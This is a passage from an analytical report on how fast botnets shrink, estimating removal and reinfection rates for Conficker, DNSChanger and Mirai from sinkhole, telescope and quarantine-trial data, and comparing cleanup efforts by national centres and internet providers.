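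The estimated rate of decline also depends on how researchers select infections. Suppose a botnet stays the same size, and each day it gains equal numbers of infections with the 5-day and two-year half-lives. Researchers who followed new infections would find a median lifetime of about 27 days. But infections with the 5-day half-life end so quickly that they make up less than 1% of the machines infected at any one time. Researchers who started with all the machines infected today would therefore find half of them still infected almost two years later.

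Real botnets show this pattern, at least when researchers count identifiers. Hajime identifiers had a median lifetime of 5.55 hours and a mean of 96.7 hours, yet 38% of those present on an average day had been active for more than 24 hours before the day began. In Mozi, Mohammed and colleagues found a median lifetime of 10.44 hours in 2025, but 83 well-connected bots stayed active for the whole measurement period.

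### How many silent days count as removal

Researchers who observe a botnet from outside have only a list of sightings of infected computers, so they need a rule for how many days without a sighting count as removal.

If the rule is too short, machines that are still infected will count as clean. Suppose an instrument has a probability *p* of detecting an infected machine on any given day, and the days are independent. The chance of missing the machine for *n* days in a row is

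(1 − *p*)^*n*

If an infected machine has a 50% chance of being detected each day, it will go unseen for a week less than 1% of the time. If the daily chance is 10%, it will go unseen for a week 48% of the time, and the rule would have to require 29 days without a sighting to bring the error below 5%. These figures are optimistic because real sightings tend to cluster, for instance when someone turns off a computer before going on holiday.

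*BotScan* (2026) describes probes of botnet control servers every two days for 20 days, in which the median server answered one probe in ten. A live server with that response rate would fail to answer all ten probes about 35% of the time. Ordinary bots may answer more or less often, but silence is weak evidence that a machine is gone unless researchers know how often live machines respond.

A rule that requires a long silence, by contrast, hides reinfection. A camera might be infected for three days, then clean for four, and repeat this pattern for four weeks. If three silent days count as removal, the record shows four infections of three days each, but if seven are required, it shows one infection of 24 days. The estimated removal rate for the same camera is 33% a day under the first rule and 4% a day under the second.

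The long rule records fewer new infections and fewer removals, so *b* and μ both fall while γ stays about the same. Both rules are valid. The short one measures how long the malware keeps running, and the long one measures how long the device remains easy to infect. But μ and *b* have to come from the same rule.

The rule also affects the end of a study, when there hasn't been enough time to confirm that a silent machine is clean. For this reason, *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* treated infections seen in the last 14 days as censored. It measured each lifetime from the first sighting to the last, so an infection seen on only one day had a lifetime of zero. The Windows median was zero because at least half of the Windows infections were seen on only one day, though they may have lasted longer.

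Verstegen tracked customers infected with Mirai for two weeks, then watched for two more weeks to see whose bots reappeared. He treated those customers as still infected at 336 hours and censored their lifetimes at that point. He gave bots that never reappeared after the starting time a random lifetime between 1 and 12 hours, because zeros can cause problems in the statistical models. Differences of a few hours between the shortest lifetimes in that dataset therefore mean very little.

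The total can also fall late if machines stay on the list until they have been silent for a set period. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) gives an example from scans of ordinary computers. On 18 March the scan data listed 9,873 Iranian hosts, but 6,170 of them had stopped answering and were waiting to be removed, so only about 3,700 were still responding. In a steady exponential decline, a fixed delay shifts the whole curve later without changing the estimate of γ. After a sudden drop, the count will be too high until the silent period has passed.

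## Conficker: cleanup after the attackers had gone

Criminals who still control a botnet can affect the count of infected machines by infecting new ones, moving bots to another server or updating the malware. Conficker's makers lost most of their control within months, and defenders kept logging the infected machines for more than five years. The defenders' record of the decline is therefore about as close as anyone has come to measuring cleanup alone.

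Conficker appeared in November 2008. It entered Windows computers through a security hole that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A version released in late December could also spread on USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. According to Asghari and colleagues, Microsoft, antivirus companies, domain registries and academics responded by forming the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the domains the bots would look up. Small mistakes in March let the attackers reach some of the bots and update them. In April the updated bots began selling fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. The attackers later abandoned the botnet. The sinkhole logs used in their study run from February 2009 to September 2014.

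### The worm could still spread

A sinkhole cuts bots off from their orders, but Conficker didn't need orders to infect other machines. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, puts the number of infected systems above seven million in late October 2009. In the typical country the count kept rising until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the sinkholing. The relevant patches had all come out by early 2009, and the police made their arrests in 2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of unprotected computers, and that some companies may also have stopped it from reinfecting their networks.

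New infections may have continued even as the count later fell. Because the decline was so slow, even rare new infections would make a large difference to μ. If each infected machine passed the worm to one other machine every two years, *b* would be about 0.0096 a week. Adding this to the median γ of 0.009 gives a μ of about 0.019, about twice the measured rate of decline.

Conficker was still spreading in 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. We can't use that number to calculate *b*, because a vendor may count the same computer every time the worm comes back.

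### From the sinkhole log to a curve

The log contained about 178 million different addresses a year. Asghari and colleagues studied 62 countries: the OECD members (mostly wealthy countries), the rest of the European Union, and others with many Conficker or spam bots. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address. They also left out Malaysia, where the count dropped and fluctuated for months at a time, probably because someone was filtering traffic leaving the country.

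The infection measure for each country was the average number of unique IP addresses seen per hour, which limits overcounting when computers change addresses. If people gradually used their old computers for fewer hours a day, this hourly count would fall even without any cleanup.

The sinkhole sometimes failed, usually for a few hours but once for several weeks. To filter out these failures, the researchers compared each week's worldwide count with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that were furthest from it. This filter removes sudden drops that quickly reverse, but not a gradual loss of coverage.

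They then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers to compare large and small countries. This does not change γ if the subscriber number is fixed, but using a number that grows each year would make the decline look faster, because new subscribers lower the infected share.

The last step was to fit a curve in two parts. Before the peak, at time *t*ₚ, the curve is

bots(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

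and from the peak onwards it is

bots(*t*) = *H* e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

The first part is logistic growth. The count rises almost exponentially at first, at rate *r*, then levels off towards a ceiling, *K*. It reaches half of *K* at time *t*₀. The second part is the exponential decline from the previous section, starting from the peak height, *H*, which is set to the first part's value at *t*ₚ so that the two parts join.

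The researchers had first tried the basic epidemic model, known as SIR, which divides machines into susceptible, infected and recovered, with constant rates of movement between the groups. In this model a recovered machine can't be reinfected, which was untrue of Conficker, and constant rates are hard to believe over six years. The model still fitted the data reasonably well, but in some countries several different combinations of rates fitted equally well. That would be acceptable for a forecast, but it was a serious problem for these researchers because they wanted to compare the rates themselves.

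The two-part curve avoids the problem because it doesn't separate new infections from removals. It fitted every country closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1, and it fitted better than both SIR and a Weibull curve in almost all of them. A high R² is easier to get with a series this smooth, so the better evidence is that the decline looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The exception was China, where the count dropped sharply near the end of 2010, perhaps because machines moved to IPv6, a newer type of address that the sinkhole couldn't record.

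The decline lacks the fast early removals seen in the previous section's mixture of short and long infections, probably because the fit starts about two years after the worm appeared. By then, most of the remaining infections would have been long-lasting.

### How fast Conficker declined

This is what the rates in slow, median and fast countries imply if they stay constant:

| Country | γ (per week) | Decline per year | Half-life | Share left after five years |
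|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 27% |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks | 10% |
| Fastest | over 0.013 | over 50% | under a year | 3% or less |

These rates vary much less than the peaks. At the peak, the hourly count ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. Belarus had the fastest decline even though its peak was well above the median, so infections didn't necessarily decline slowly in heavily infected countries.

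Asghari and colleagues found that software piracy and a standard index of how developed a country's computing and communications are together explained 78% of the variation in peaks, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times those of countries with low piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable the copy, so they miss the patches and Microsoft's removal tool.

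They had much less success in explaining the rates of decline.

### National anti-botnet centres

Several governments and industry groups had set up centres to speed cleanup. Germany's centre, Botfrei, opened in 2010. It identified customers with infected computers, had their internet providers notify them, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar programmes, and Finland had run one since 2005.

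If these programmes worked, countries with them should have had higher values of γ. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with and without them using a rank-sum test, which ranks all the countries by γ and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. Countries with centres tended to have low peaks, but so did similar wealthy countries without them.

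The test is good evidence that the centres had no large effect, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because so few countries had them. Botfrei, the German centre, also opened late. Staff at the industry association behind it told the researchers that much of the response to Conficker had happened by then.

In 2010, home internet providers' networks held 89% of the bots in Germany and 64% in Japan, and the shares in 2013 were similar. These data mostly rule out the explanation that the centres worked with home providers while the infections were in offices and universities.

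The Netherlands is an exception. The share of its bots on home providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, or from about 2.6 bots on those networks for each one elsewhere in the country to 0.6. For that to happen, γ must have been about 0.009 a week higher on the home networks than elsewhere, a difference as large as the median country's rate of decline. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own cleanup programmes at the time. These figures suggest that a national comparison could miss what individual providers achieved, although one country's data can't prove that the programmes were responsible.

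Another explanation is that the centres ignored Conficker, although participants in Germany and the Netherlands told the researchers that they had passed the sinkhole data on to providers. The providers may have done little with it because a botnet with no one in control didn't seem urgent. Other organisations made that judgement. Jisc (2014), which runs the network used by British universities, stopped searching its own traffic records for Conficker because the threat was low and the searches produced only a handful of alerts a day, but it continued to pass on reports from outside groups such as Shadowserver.

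Asghari and colleagues reply that the centres still failed if providers ignored the data, because the centres' job was to get providers to act. They also argue that the providers were wrong to see the infections as harmless. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the addresses with infections from GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker log. The overlap was 6% when they compared the logs day by day, which reduces errors from computers changing addresses.

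Both replies seem right, but neither helps much in estimating how fast a dangerous botnet would shrink. If providers put little effort into removing Conficker because it was harmless, its γ mainly measures the effect of antivirus software, automatic updates and the replacement of old computers. A botnet causing visible damage might shrink faster.

It might not decline much faster, though, because some people are hard to reach. Two North American providers told the researchers that they had notified customers about Conficker, but some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. Paul Vixie, whose organisation collected sinkhole data, wrote in CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012) that they had run out of ideas for getting people to care.

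### Waiting for old computers to disappear

Conficker can't infect Windows 7, which came out in 2009. Each time someone replaced an infected computer with a new one, the botnet lost a machine without anyone having to clean it. Asghari and colleagues used the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions, between January 2011 and June 2013 to estimate how quickly this was happening.

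In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. If infected computers were replaced as often as others, it should have declined at least as fast, because antivirus software and repairs also removed infections. The two rates of decline were only weakly correlated across countries (0.26).

Asghari and colleagues conclude that people with infected computers were less likely than average to upgrade. This fits with the role of piracy, and they suggest that some infections may have been on forgotten machines with no regular user. But reinfection could produce the same result, because if the worm kept reinfecting the old computers that remained, the number of infections would fall more slowly than the number of old computers.

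The comparison is rough because the market shares come from visits to about three million websites. An old computer that is left on but rarely used to browse the web would hardly affect the market share, yet it could contact the sinkhole every day. XP's share also falls when people buy another computer and keep the old one.

### Did the decline continue?

A million infected machines at the start of 2015 would have shrunk to about 4,000 by December 2026 if the median rate had continued, or to about 45,000 at the slow rate.

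The worldwide total should end up closer to the higher number, because slow countries make up a growing share of the botnet. If half the million machines were in median countries and half in slow ones, about 24,000 would remain, more than nine out of ten of them in the slow countries. A worldwide forecast based on the typical country's 2014 rate would therefore be much too low.

Checking such a forecast requires two counts made in the same way, and the published worldwide figures aren't comparable. In 2011, SecurityWeek reported at least four million addresses a day, which it took to mean about two million computers. Vixie wrote in March 2012 that the number of victims had not fallen below six million. DomainTools gives more than 700,000 addresses for about 2015. These are the half-lives we would get by combining the last figure with each of the earlier ones:

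| Starting figure | Half-life up to 2015 |
|---|---|
| 6 million victims, 2012 | about 60 weeks |
| 4 million daily addresses, 2011 | about 90 weeks |
| 2 million computers, 2011 | about 150 weeks |

The middle row is the most reasonable comparison because both of its figures are counts of addresses. Its result is not far from the median country's 77 weeks. But both counts are round numbers, and the second may have covered a different length of time from the first.

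Shadowserver's *Dashboard* provides more consistent data by country, but goes back two years at most. Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre has published counts for longer. Hong Kong was not one of the 62 countries, so its counts can be used to test the rates in a new place as well as in later years.

HKCERT reported 565 unique addresses with Conficker in the first quarter of 2019. Its security report for the third quarter of 2024, *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024), lists 130. The count therefore fell with a γ of 0.0051 a week, or a half-life of about 135 weeks. At the median rate, it would have fallen from 565 to 43 over the same period, and at the slow rate to 135.

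The slow rate predicted Conficker's decline remarkably well, but partly by luck. The count fell 22.6% in the last quarter alone, from about 168. If the series had ended one quarter earlier, the half-life would have been 157 weeks. With or without that quarter, there is no sign that removal had sped up to the median rate.

HKCERT's counts combine data from multiple outside sources, 19 of them for its 2014 reports, so a change in the sources could look like a change in the number of infections. The centre's own cleanup campaign probably explains little of the decline. Since 2013 it has asked local providers to help remove several botnets, but Conficker was not among those it named in 2019.

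We also can't tell from the Hong Kong data whether cleanup slowed over time. The number of infected machines there may have fallen slowly from the beginning, or it may have fallen at the median rate until only the most neglected machines were left. Distinguishing these would require counts from the early 2010s made the same way.

### DNSChanger: a botnet with a deadline

DNSChanger is a useful comparison because its victims had a strong reason to fix their computers. The malware changed infected computers' settings so that they looked up website addresses on the criminals' servers, which could direct them to fraudulent pages.

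On 8 November 2011 the FBI seized these servers. Switching them off would have cut hundreds of thousands of people off from most of the internet, so the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium ran replacements under a court order. The replacements gave correct answers and logged the address of each computer that used them, so they also worked as a sinkhole. The order was due to expire in March 2012, but the court extended it to 9 July.

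SlashGear's *DNSChanger* (2012) gives a count for the first day and one for the day before the shutdown. F-Secure, a security company, reported a figure in between:

| Period | Addresses at start | Addresses at end | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November to 11 June | 551,436 | just over 300,000 | about 250 days |
| 11 June to 8 July | just over 300,000 | 210,851 | about 50 days |
| Whole period | 551,436 | 210,851 | 175 days |

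Over the whole period, DNSChanger declined about three times as fast as Conficker did in the median country. Even so, people working on the cleanup were disappointed. Kaeo (2012), in *Cyber Crime Remediation*, called the results up to May "lukewarm at best".

The decline seems to have sped up in the last four weeks, possibly because of the deadline. Researchers at Georgia Tech compared providers that had notified customers in different ways, using one that had done nothing as a baseline. They found that online news coverage had little effect until a few days before the shutdown, according to Dark Reading's *How Best To Break The News To Users That They're A Bot* (2013). Phone calls worked best, and notices with bills also worked well. In announcing the study, the industry group M3AAWG (2013) also recommended direct warnings, such as the ones Google showed to infected visitors. The providers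 chose their own methods, so some of the differences may come from the providers or their customers.

But part of the final drop probably came from many office computers being off for the weekend rather than from cleanup, because the 8 July count was taken on a Sunday and the 11 June count on a Monday. If the Sunday count was a fifth too low, the half-life for those four weeks would be about 140 days, not 50.

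Some infected machines also disappeared from the log because their providers rerouted their lookups. In an email sent three days before the shutdown, Fried (2012), who had helped build a website for checking computers, wrote that some providers had notified customers aggressively and others had done nothing. Some had redirected affected customers to the providers' own lookup servers. Those customers could keep browsing and were no longer counted, but their computers still had the malware. Kaeo (2012), in *DNS Changer*, warned that this rerouting could also make the checking websites show infected computers as clean.

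The log could also be wrong in the other direction. DNSChanger often changed the settings of home routers, and a router kept using the replacement servers even after the owner had cleaned every computer in the house. The log counted addresses with bad settings, and those settings could last for more or less time than the malware itself.

According to a Threatpost article reposted by Vulners, 2.5 million infected systems contacted the servers three weeks after the arrests, and the number was down to 350,000 by April. These figures would give a much faster decline, with a half-life of about seven weeks, but the 2.5 million can't be a daily count like those in Kaeo's chart, which only goes up to 900,000 addresses. It may be a total for several weeks, in which one computer could appear under many addresses.

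It isn't clear that the replacement servers helped with cleanup. Gregory Pendergast, a reader commenting on Krebs on Security's *Half of Fortune 500s, US Govt. Still Infected with DNSChanger Trojan* (2012), suggested that they might have slowed it, because people who can't browse the web tend to call for help. The shutdown in July could have tested this, but it also ended the count of infected computers. By then, according to *DNSChanger Wrap Up*, a post on F-Secure's blog, many large providers had reportedly set up substitute servers, so many of the remaining victims may never have noticed the shutdown.

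## Mirai: removal while the malware keeps spreading

Unlike Conficker's operators, Mirai's still controlled their bots while researchers counted them. The bots kept looking for new victims, and from October 2016 several groups ran competing versions. The total number of bots therefore depended on how fast the malware spread as well as how fast infections ended. Researchers also followed individual infected customers at one internet provider, so the rate at which the total fell can be compared with how long an infection lasted.

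Mirai infects routers, cameras, video recorders and similar devices. Each infected device, or bot, probes random addresses for devices that accept logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine remotely. When it finds one, it tries ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair works, the bot reports the device to a server, and a separate program called a loader logs in and installs the malware. Mirai then deletes its own file and runs only in memory, so a reboot removes it. It also kills rival malware and shuts down the services it used to get in, which keeps most competitors out until the next reboot.

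### The rise and fall of the total

Antonakakis and colleagues identified Mirai's probes by the copy of the target's address that each one contained. Ordinary traffic would match this pattern by accident about once in 4.3 billion packets. Over seven months, they expected about 86 accidental matches and recorded 116.2 billion probes from 55.4 million addresses. Because hosts' addresses changed over time, they measured the botnet's size by counting only the hosts scanning at the start of each hour.

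The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016. It had 11,000 bots within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. The study gives an early doubling time of 76 minutes, but growth can't have stayed that fast for long. At that rate the botnet would have doubled more than fifteen times in 20 hours, and growing from 11,000 to 64,500 takes only about two and a half doublings.

In September the total levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, which means that new infections and removals were roughly in balance. On 26 November a new variant began to exploit a flaw in the system that providers use to manage home routers remotely. The total peaked near 600,000 at the end of the month and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Taking the fall as 90 days:

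γ = ln(600,000 / 100,000) / 90 = 0.020 a day

This is a half-life of about 35 days, roughly one-fifteenth of Conficker's in the median country. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The total was about 329,000 on 21 September, before the router attack, and measuring from then to late February gives a half-life of about 99 days.

The 35-day figure is shorter because it includes the routers infected in November. Many were in European networks that had previously had few infected devices, and by 10 December those networks had dropped back down the rankings. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers soon after the attack. That quick fix for one flaw is weak evidence of how fast owners of cameras and video recorders remove Mirai.

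Three providers also had a large effect on the 99-day figure. Between September and February, Telefónica Colombia's count fell by 98.5%, the Vietnamese provider VNPT's by 90% and Claro's by 80%. Together they accounted for 30% of the total losses, and without them the half-life would have been about 120 days. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that some operators may have acted against Mirai, though a telescope can't show whether they cleaned the devices or blocked their scanning.

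The decay rate, γ, is a net rate whichever starting date we choose. Someone published Mirai's source code on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. By mid-October two newer groups had overtaken the original botnet at a large American provider, judging by how often machines there looked up the servers' names. When one group takes a device from another, the total number of bots stays the same. When a group adds a new password or exploit, the devices it gains offset removals elsewhere. The removal rate, μ, could therefore have been much higher than 2% a day.

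### A trial of quarantine

Çetin and colleagues followed individual infections at a European provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider put 40 in quarantine, emailed 40, and did not notify the other 43 for two weeks.

Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved web domains, including banking, webmail and cleanup tools. Any other page led to a notice about the infection and how to remove it. The email contained the same advice. Customers could restore their connection by filling in a form that asked what they had done, so they could leave quarantine without fixing anything.

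The researchers looked for each customer in Shadowserver's reports, a telescope's data and the logs of honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable devices and record who attacks them. They tracked customers for 14 days and then watched for another 21. If a customer reappeared during those 21 days, they recorded the infection as still present on day 14. This happened with 34 customers across the whole project, about 15%. The provider's records linked addresses to accounts, so address churn did not affect the results.

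The project also covered three groups that were not randomly assigned. One consisted of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a less clear notice. The other two, customers of its business service and customers of its cheaper brand, received no notice.

| Group | Customers | Median lifetime | Clean after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 26 hours | 92% |
| Email | 40 | 74 hours | 77% |
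| No notice | 43 | 66 hours | 74% |
| Earlier quarantine, not randomised | 97 | 27 hours | 88% |
| Cheaper brand, no notice, not randomised | 61 | 51 hours | 74% |
| Business, no notice, not randomised | 62 | 198 hours | 58% |

Quarantine worked better than doing nothing, with a log-rank statistic of 4.4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance. About 3 of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks, compared with 11 of the 43 who were not notified. Because the groups were small, the true benefit could be much larger or smaller than it was in the trial. The 26-hour median is also less certain than the 92%, because none of the instruments could detect a device while its owner was in quarantine.

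Email made no detectable difference. Only half of the 16 email recipients the researchers interviewed remembered the message, while nearly everyone in quarantine remembered the notice.

Some customers removed the infection even though they misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer than the others, but about 90% of each group was clean within two weeks. Around 40% of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't know how the malware got in.

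The trial needed the group that received no notice to measure the effect of quarantine. An earlier study by Çetin and colleagues (2018) examined quarantine for ordinary malware, mainly on PCs, with no comparison group. About 85% of the Mirai infections in that study were gone after two weeks, and a reader might have credited quarantine. In the later trial, 74% of infections disappeared without any notice, so quarantine added only 18 percentage points. Mirai infections in the trial also ended more often than the PC infections in the earlier study, even though PC owners had cleanup tools and a much better idea of which machine to fix.

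### No single removal rate

If every infection in the no-notice group had the same constant chance of ending, a half-life of 66 hours would leave only 3% of customers infected after 14 days. In fact, 26% still were. A half-life of 7.2 days would match the result at 14 days, but it fails badly earlier on:

| Share of infections gone after | Observed, no notice | Constant rate, half-life 66 hours | Constant rate, half-life 7.2 days |
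|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 66 hours | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 5 days | 60% | 72% | 38% |
| 14 days | 74% | 97% | 74% |

More than a third of the infections vanished from the telescope within an hour, after one or two sightings. The rest had a half-life of about 11 days between the first hour and day 14. Their decay rate seems to have fallen during that time, from about 9% a day before day 5 to about 5% a day afterwards. But only about six customers became clean between day 5 and day 14, so the second figure is very rough.

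This matches the earlier example of a botnet with short-lived and long-lived infections. Some owners switch a device off every night, while others leave it running for months. Around half of the infected cameras and video recorders still had Mirai after 14 days, compared with about 20% of the routers and storage boxes, though there were too few devices to rule out chance. Çetin and colleagues suggest that infections on business connections lasted longer because companies rarely turn off or restart their equipment.

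Quarantine's estimated benefit therefore depends on the measure. The median removal times, 26 hours with quarantine and 66 without, suggest that it sped up removal by a factor of 2.5. The shares clean after 14 days correspond to constant half-lives of 3.8 and 7.2 days, a factor of 1.9. A single value of μ can match the early removals or the late ones but not both, and the late ones matter more for how many infections remain after a month.

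μ and γ differed greatly within this provider's network. The telescope recorded around 150 infected addresses a day among the provider's consumer customers, falling to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial. If that fall took the full five and a half months, the population half-life was about six months. Half of the infections in the no-notice group were gone in under three days, so the total could fall this slowly only because new infections nearly kept pace with removals.

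The 7.2-day half-life gives a μ of 0.096 a day, and the falling total gives a γ of about 0.004. The replication rate, *b*, is then about 0.092 a day, so we estimate that new infections replaced about 96% of those that ended. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because long-lasting infections make up more of the total than of new infections, which lowers μ for the whole population.

### The missing reinfections

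A reboot removes Mirai but leaves the weak password and the open port. To measure how quickly devices are reinfected, Çetin and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices in a lab, rebooted them and reconnected them to the internet, repeating the test three times with each. The reboot stopped Mirai on all seven. Mirai reinfected six of them, in average times ranging from less than two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage box. The seventh, a camera, refused all logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password and stayed clean for the 48 hours of the test.

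The customers' devices lasted much longer than those in the lab, where six of the seven exposed devices had lasted less than an hour on average. Only five of the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine reappeared in the five months after the initial 35-day tracking period. Most customers in the no-notice group also did not reappear for at least three weeks.

Çetin and colleagues could not explain this. Quarantined customers might have changed their passwords, left the device unplugged or reset a router in a way that closed its ports. But most customers who had received no notice also stayed clean, and they had no obvious reason to take any of these steps.

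The researchers ruled out address churn and had made sure that the no-notice group received no other security warnings. They thought it unlikely that malware their instruments couldn't recognise had taken over the devices, because the overall level of Mirai infections in the telescope data stayed about the same. This is fairly weak evidence, since a steady total doesn't show what happened to these particular devices, and the researchers accept that they can't exclude such a takeover.

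Some devices may have been exposed only briefly. The researchers give the example of a storage box that someone connects to a friend's network, where it catches Mirai, and then takes home. If the home network is safer, the infection would be short and the box would not be reinfected. This could explain some of the infections that ended within an hour, but it less easily explains those that lasted several days and then never came back.

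### Competition between variants

Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found far more reinfection in worldwide data from early 2018. He combined a telescope with 7,500 honeypots, which received login attempts from 203,920 addresses with Mirai's fingerprint over six weeks. Each bot's commands included the name of its variant, and Griffioen counted 39 variants. The largest, Miori, had infected more than 75,000 of the addresses.

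Survival studies usually have to guess when an infection began, because the first sighting may come hours later. Griffioen avoided this problem by using the flaw in Mirai's random number generator. Mirai seeds the generator with a few values, including the current time, and its probes reveal enough of the output to recover those values. This gives the start of each infection almost exactly, but the end still has to be inferred from when the probes stop.

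On an average day, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 became clean. Griffioen calculates that each infection caused an average of 1.0033 new infections before it ended. This reproduction number equals *b*/μ, and the population grows if it is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The daily figures typically varied by about 70% of their average, so the extra decimal places mean little. In these data, the population had very high turnover but almost no change in size.

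Most of that turnover came from the same devices. About 88.5% of new infections were on previously exploited systems. At 27,182 infections a day, there would be about 1.1 million in six weeks, or between five and six for each address. Reinfection took 33 hours on average, but about an hour and a half when the same variant returned. Mirai's bots report working passwords to their operators, who may use them to recover a device soon after it restarts.

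If we instead counted these devices as infected during their short clean spells, there would be only about 3,100 new infections a day. Çetin and colleagues similarly treated any return within the 35 days as the same infection, so a μ from their trial should not be combined with a *b* from Griffioen's data.

The different rules do not fully explain why so few of the European provider's customers came back. Only five of the 97 reappeared after the 35 days, when any sighting counted as a reinfection. Address churn could explain part of the gap, because Griffioen tracked devices by address, and a provider can reassign an address from one infected household to another. The European network may also have had fewer permanently exposed devices than the South American and Asian networks where most Mirai infections were in 2016.

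Takeovers by rival variants were less common than reinfection by the same malware. About 28,000 devices changed from one variant to another at least once, while 175,000 had only one variant throughout. The operator of a small botnet loses a device whether a competitor takes it over or a cleanup removes the malware, so a μ measured for one variant includes both. A takeover of one Mirai variant by another does not change the total number of devices infected with Mirai.

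Mirai also failed to lock out competitors completely, because it scanned two Telnet ports for victims but protected only one of them after infection. As a result, 8.9% of infected devices had more than one variant at the same time. A study that counts infections by variant would count these devices more than once.

Some infections ended because the malware didn't suit the device. In one network, two variants lasted 106 and 32 minutes on average, while others stayed on devices at similar addresses for much longer. Infections by Hajime, the separate peer-to-peer botnet, lasted nine times as long as the average there. Griffioen ruled out a power cut or coordinated cleanup because the devices restarted at different times, and concluded that the malware was probably causing many of the reboots. Such removals would become rarer if the operators improved their software, even if defenders changed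 nothing.

Operators could also increase *b* very quickly. After the operators of a variant called Masuta added a single password, the default for an old video recorder, it grew from 810 to 3,455 devices in Vietnam in one day. No plausible change in cleanup could have offset that. But the password worked on only a limited number of recorders, so growth at that speed had to stop once Masuta had found them.

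Operators may have kept the whole Mirai family alive by infecting devices directly. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen, 2020) reports that Mirai and its variants would die out without continuous bootstrapping, meaning repeated pushes from operators to infect devices. This seems to conflict with a reproduction number slightly above 1. Both findings can be right if the measured number includes devices that operators infected themselves. In that case, the bots on their own infected fewer devices than they lost.

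With *b* and μ so close, slowing the spread should be enough to shrink the botnet, even without extra cleaning of devices. Griffioen tested a server that answers Mirai's probes as if it were a vulnerable device and keeps the connection open for as long as possible. A bot can try passwords on at most 128 connections at once, so it can't attack real devices while fake ones occupy all 128. One server, costing €35 a month, tied up 48% of all Mirai-infected devices and cut password-guessing attempts by about half.

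If *b* equalled μ and then fell by half, the population would decline at half the removal rate. With removal at the trial's rough average of 7.2 days, its half-life would be about 14 days. This estimate is optimistic, since operators could change the malware to avoid the trap. Griffioen estimates from simulations that a few thousand such servers could contain malware of this kind.

### Differences between providers

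Providers can try to slow the spread by closing the ports that Mirai uses, or speed up removal by helping customers clean their devices. Noroozian and colleagues compared the two approaches across 342 broadband providers in 83 countries, using telescope data from January 2016 to May 2020. The number of subscribers explained about 55% of the variation in infections, but some providers had a thousand times as many infections as others of similar size.

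The researchers measured exposure by using internet-wide scans to count devices that answered on Telnet and other ports used by Mirai. Most providers had reduced this number over time. The researchers measured general cleanup by the fall in each provider's infections with other malware, assuming that a provider good at removing one kind would be good at removing another. They then built a statistical model of average Mirai infections from 2018 to 2020 that also accounted for each provider's size, its earlier infections and the country's level of computing development.

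Reducing the number of exposed devices had no significant effect, but general cleanup did. The quarter of providers with the largest falls in Windows and other conventional malware had a Mirai infection rate at least 29% lower than the quarter with the smallest. For other malware on household devices, the difference was at least 48%.

Noroozian and colleagues suggest that closing ports did little because newer variants had switched to other ports. They also point out that infections might have been even higher if providers had left the ports open. The scans are a crude measure of risk because they count every device that responds, including those with strong passwords.

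In late 2017, a Mirai variant spread in one Japanese provider's network through a popular brand of device that had no automatic updates. After public warnings, the number of devices reachable by Telnet fell sharply, and infections fell quickly with it, reaching a much lower level by February 2018. The researchers believe the provider had restricted access to Telnet, but they couldn't confirm what it had done. The two declines matched more closely at this provider than at any other in the data.

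The evidence for general cleanup is weaker than that from a randomised trial. Providers that remove more malware may differ in other ways, such as having customers who look after their equipment, and the researchers could not separate what providers did from what customers did. Still, the result fits the quarantine trial, where a provider's action clearly helped. National anti-botnet centres, by contrast, had no detectable effect on Conficker, perhaps because a provider can cut off a customer's connection, while a national centre can only pass on a warning.

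### The count after 2017

The 203,920 addresses that Griffioen saw in early 2018 are not directly comparable to Mirai's first plateau of 200,000 to 300,000 devices, because they are a total for six weeks, while the plateau is a count of devices active at the same hour. If infections in 2018 lasted a day on average, about 27,000 devices would have had Mirai at any one time.

The daily counts from Noroozian and colleagues continue until May 2020. They fell steeply after the peak in late 2016, then stayed fairly level from 2018 onward. The timing differed between countries, and Egypt peaked almost a year after most others, probably because of newer variants.

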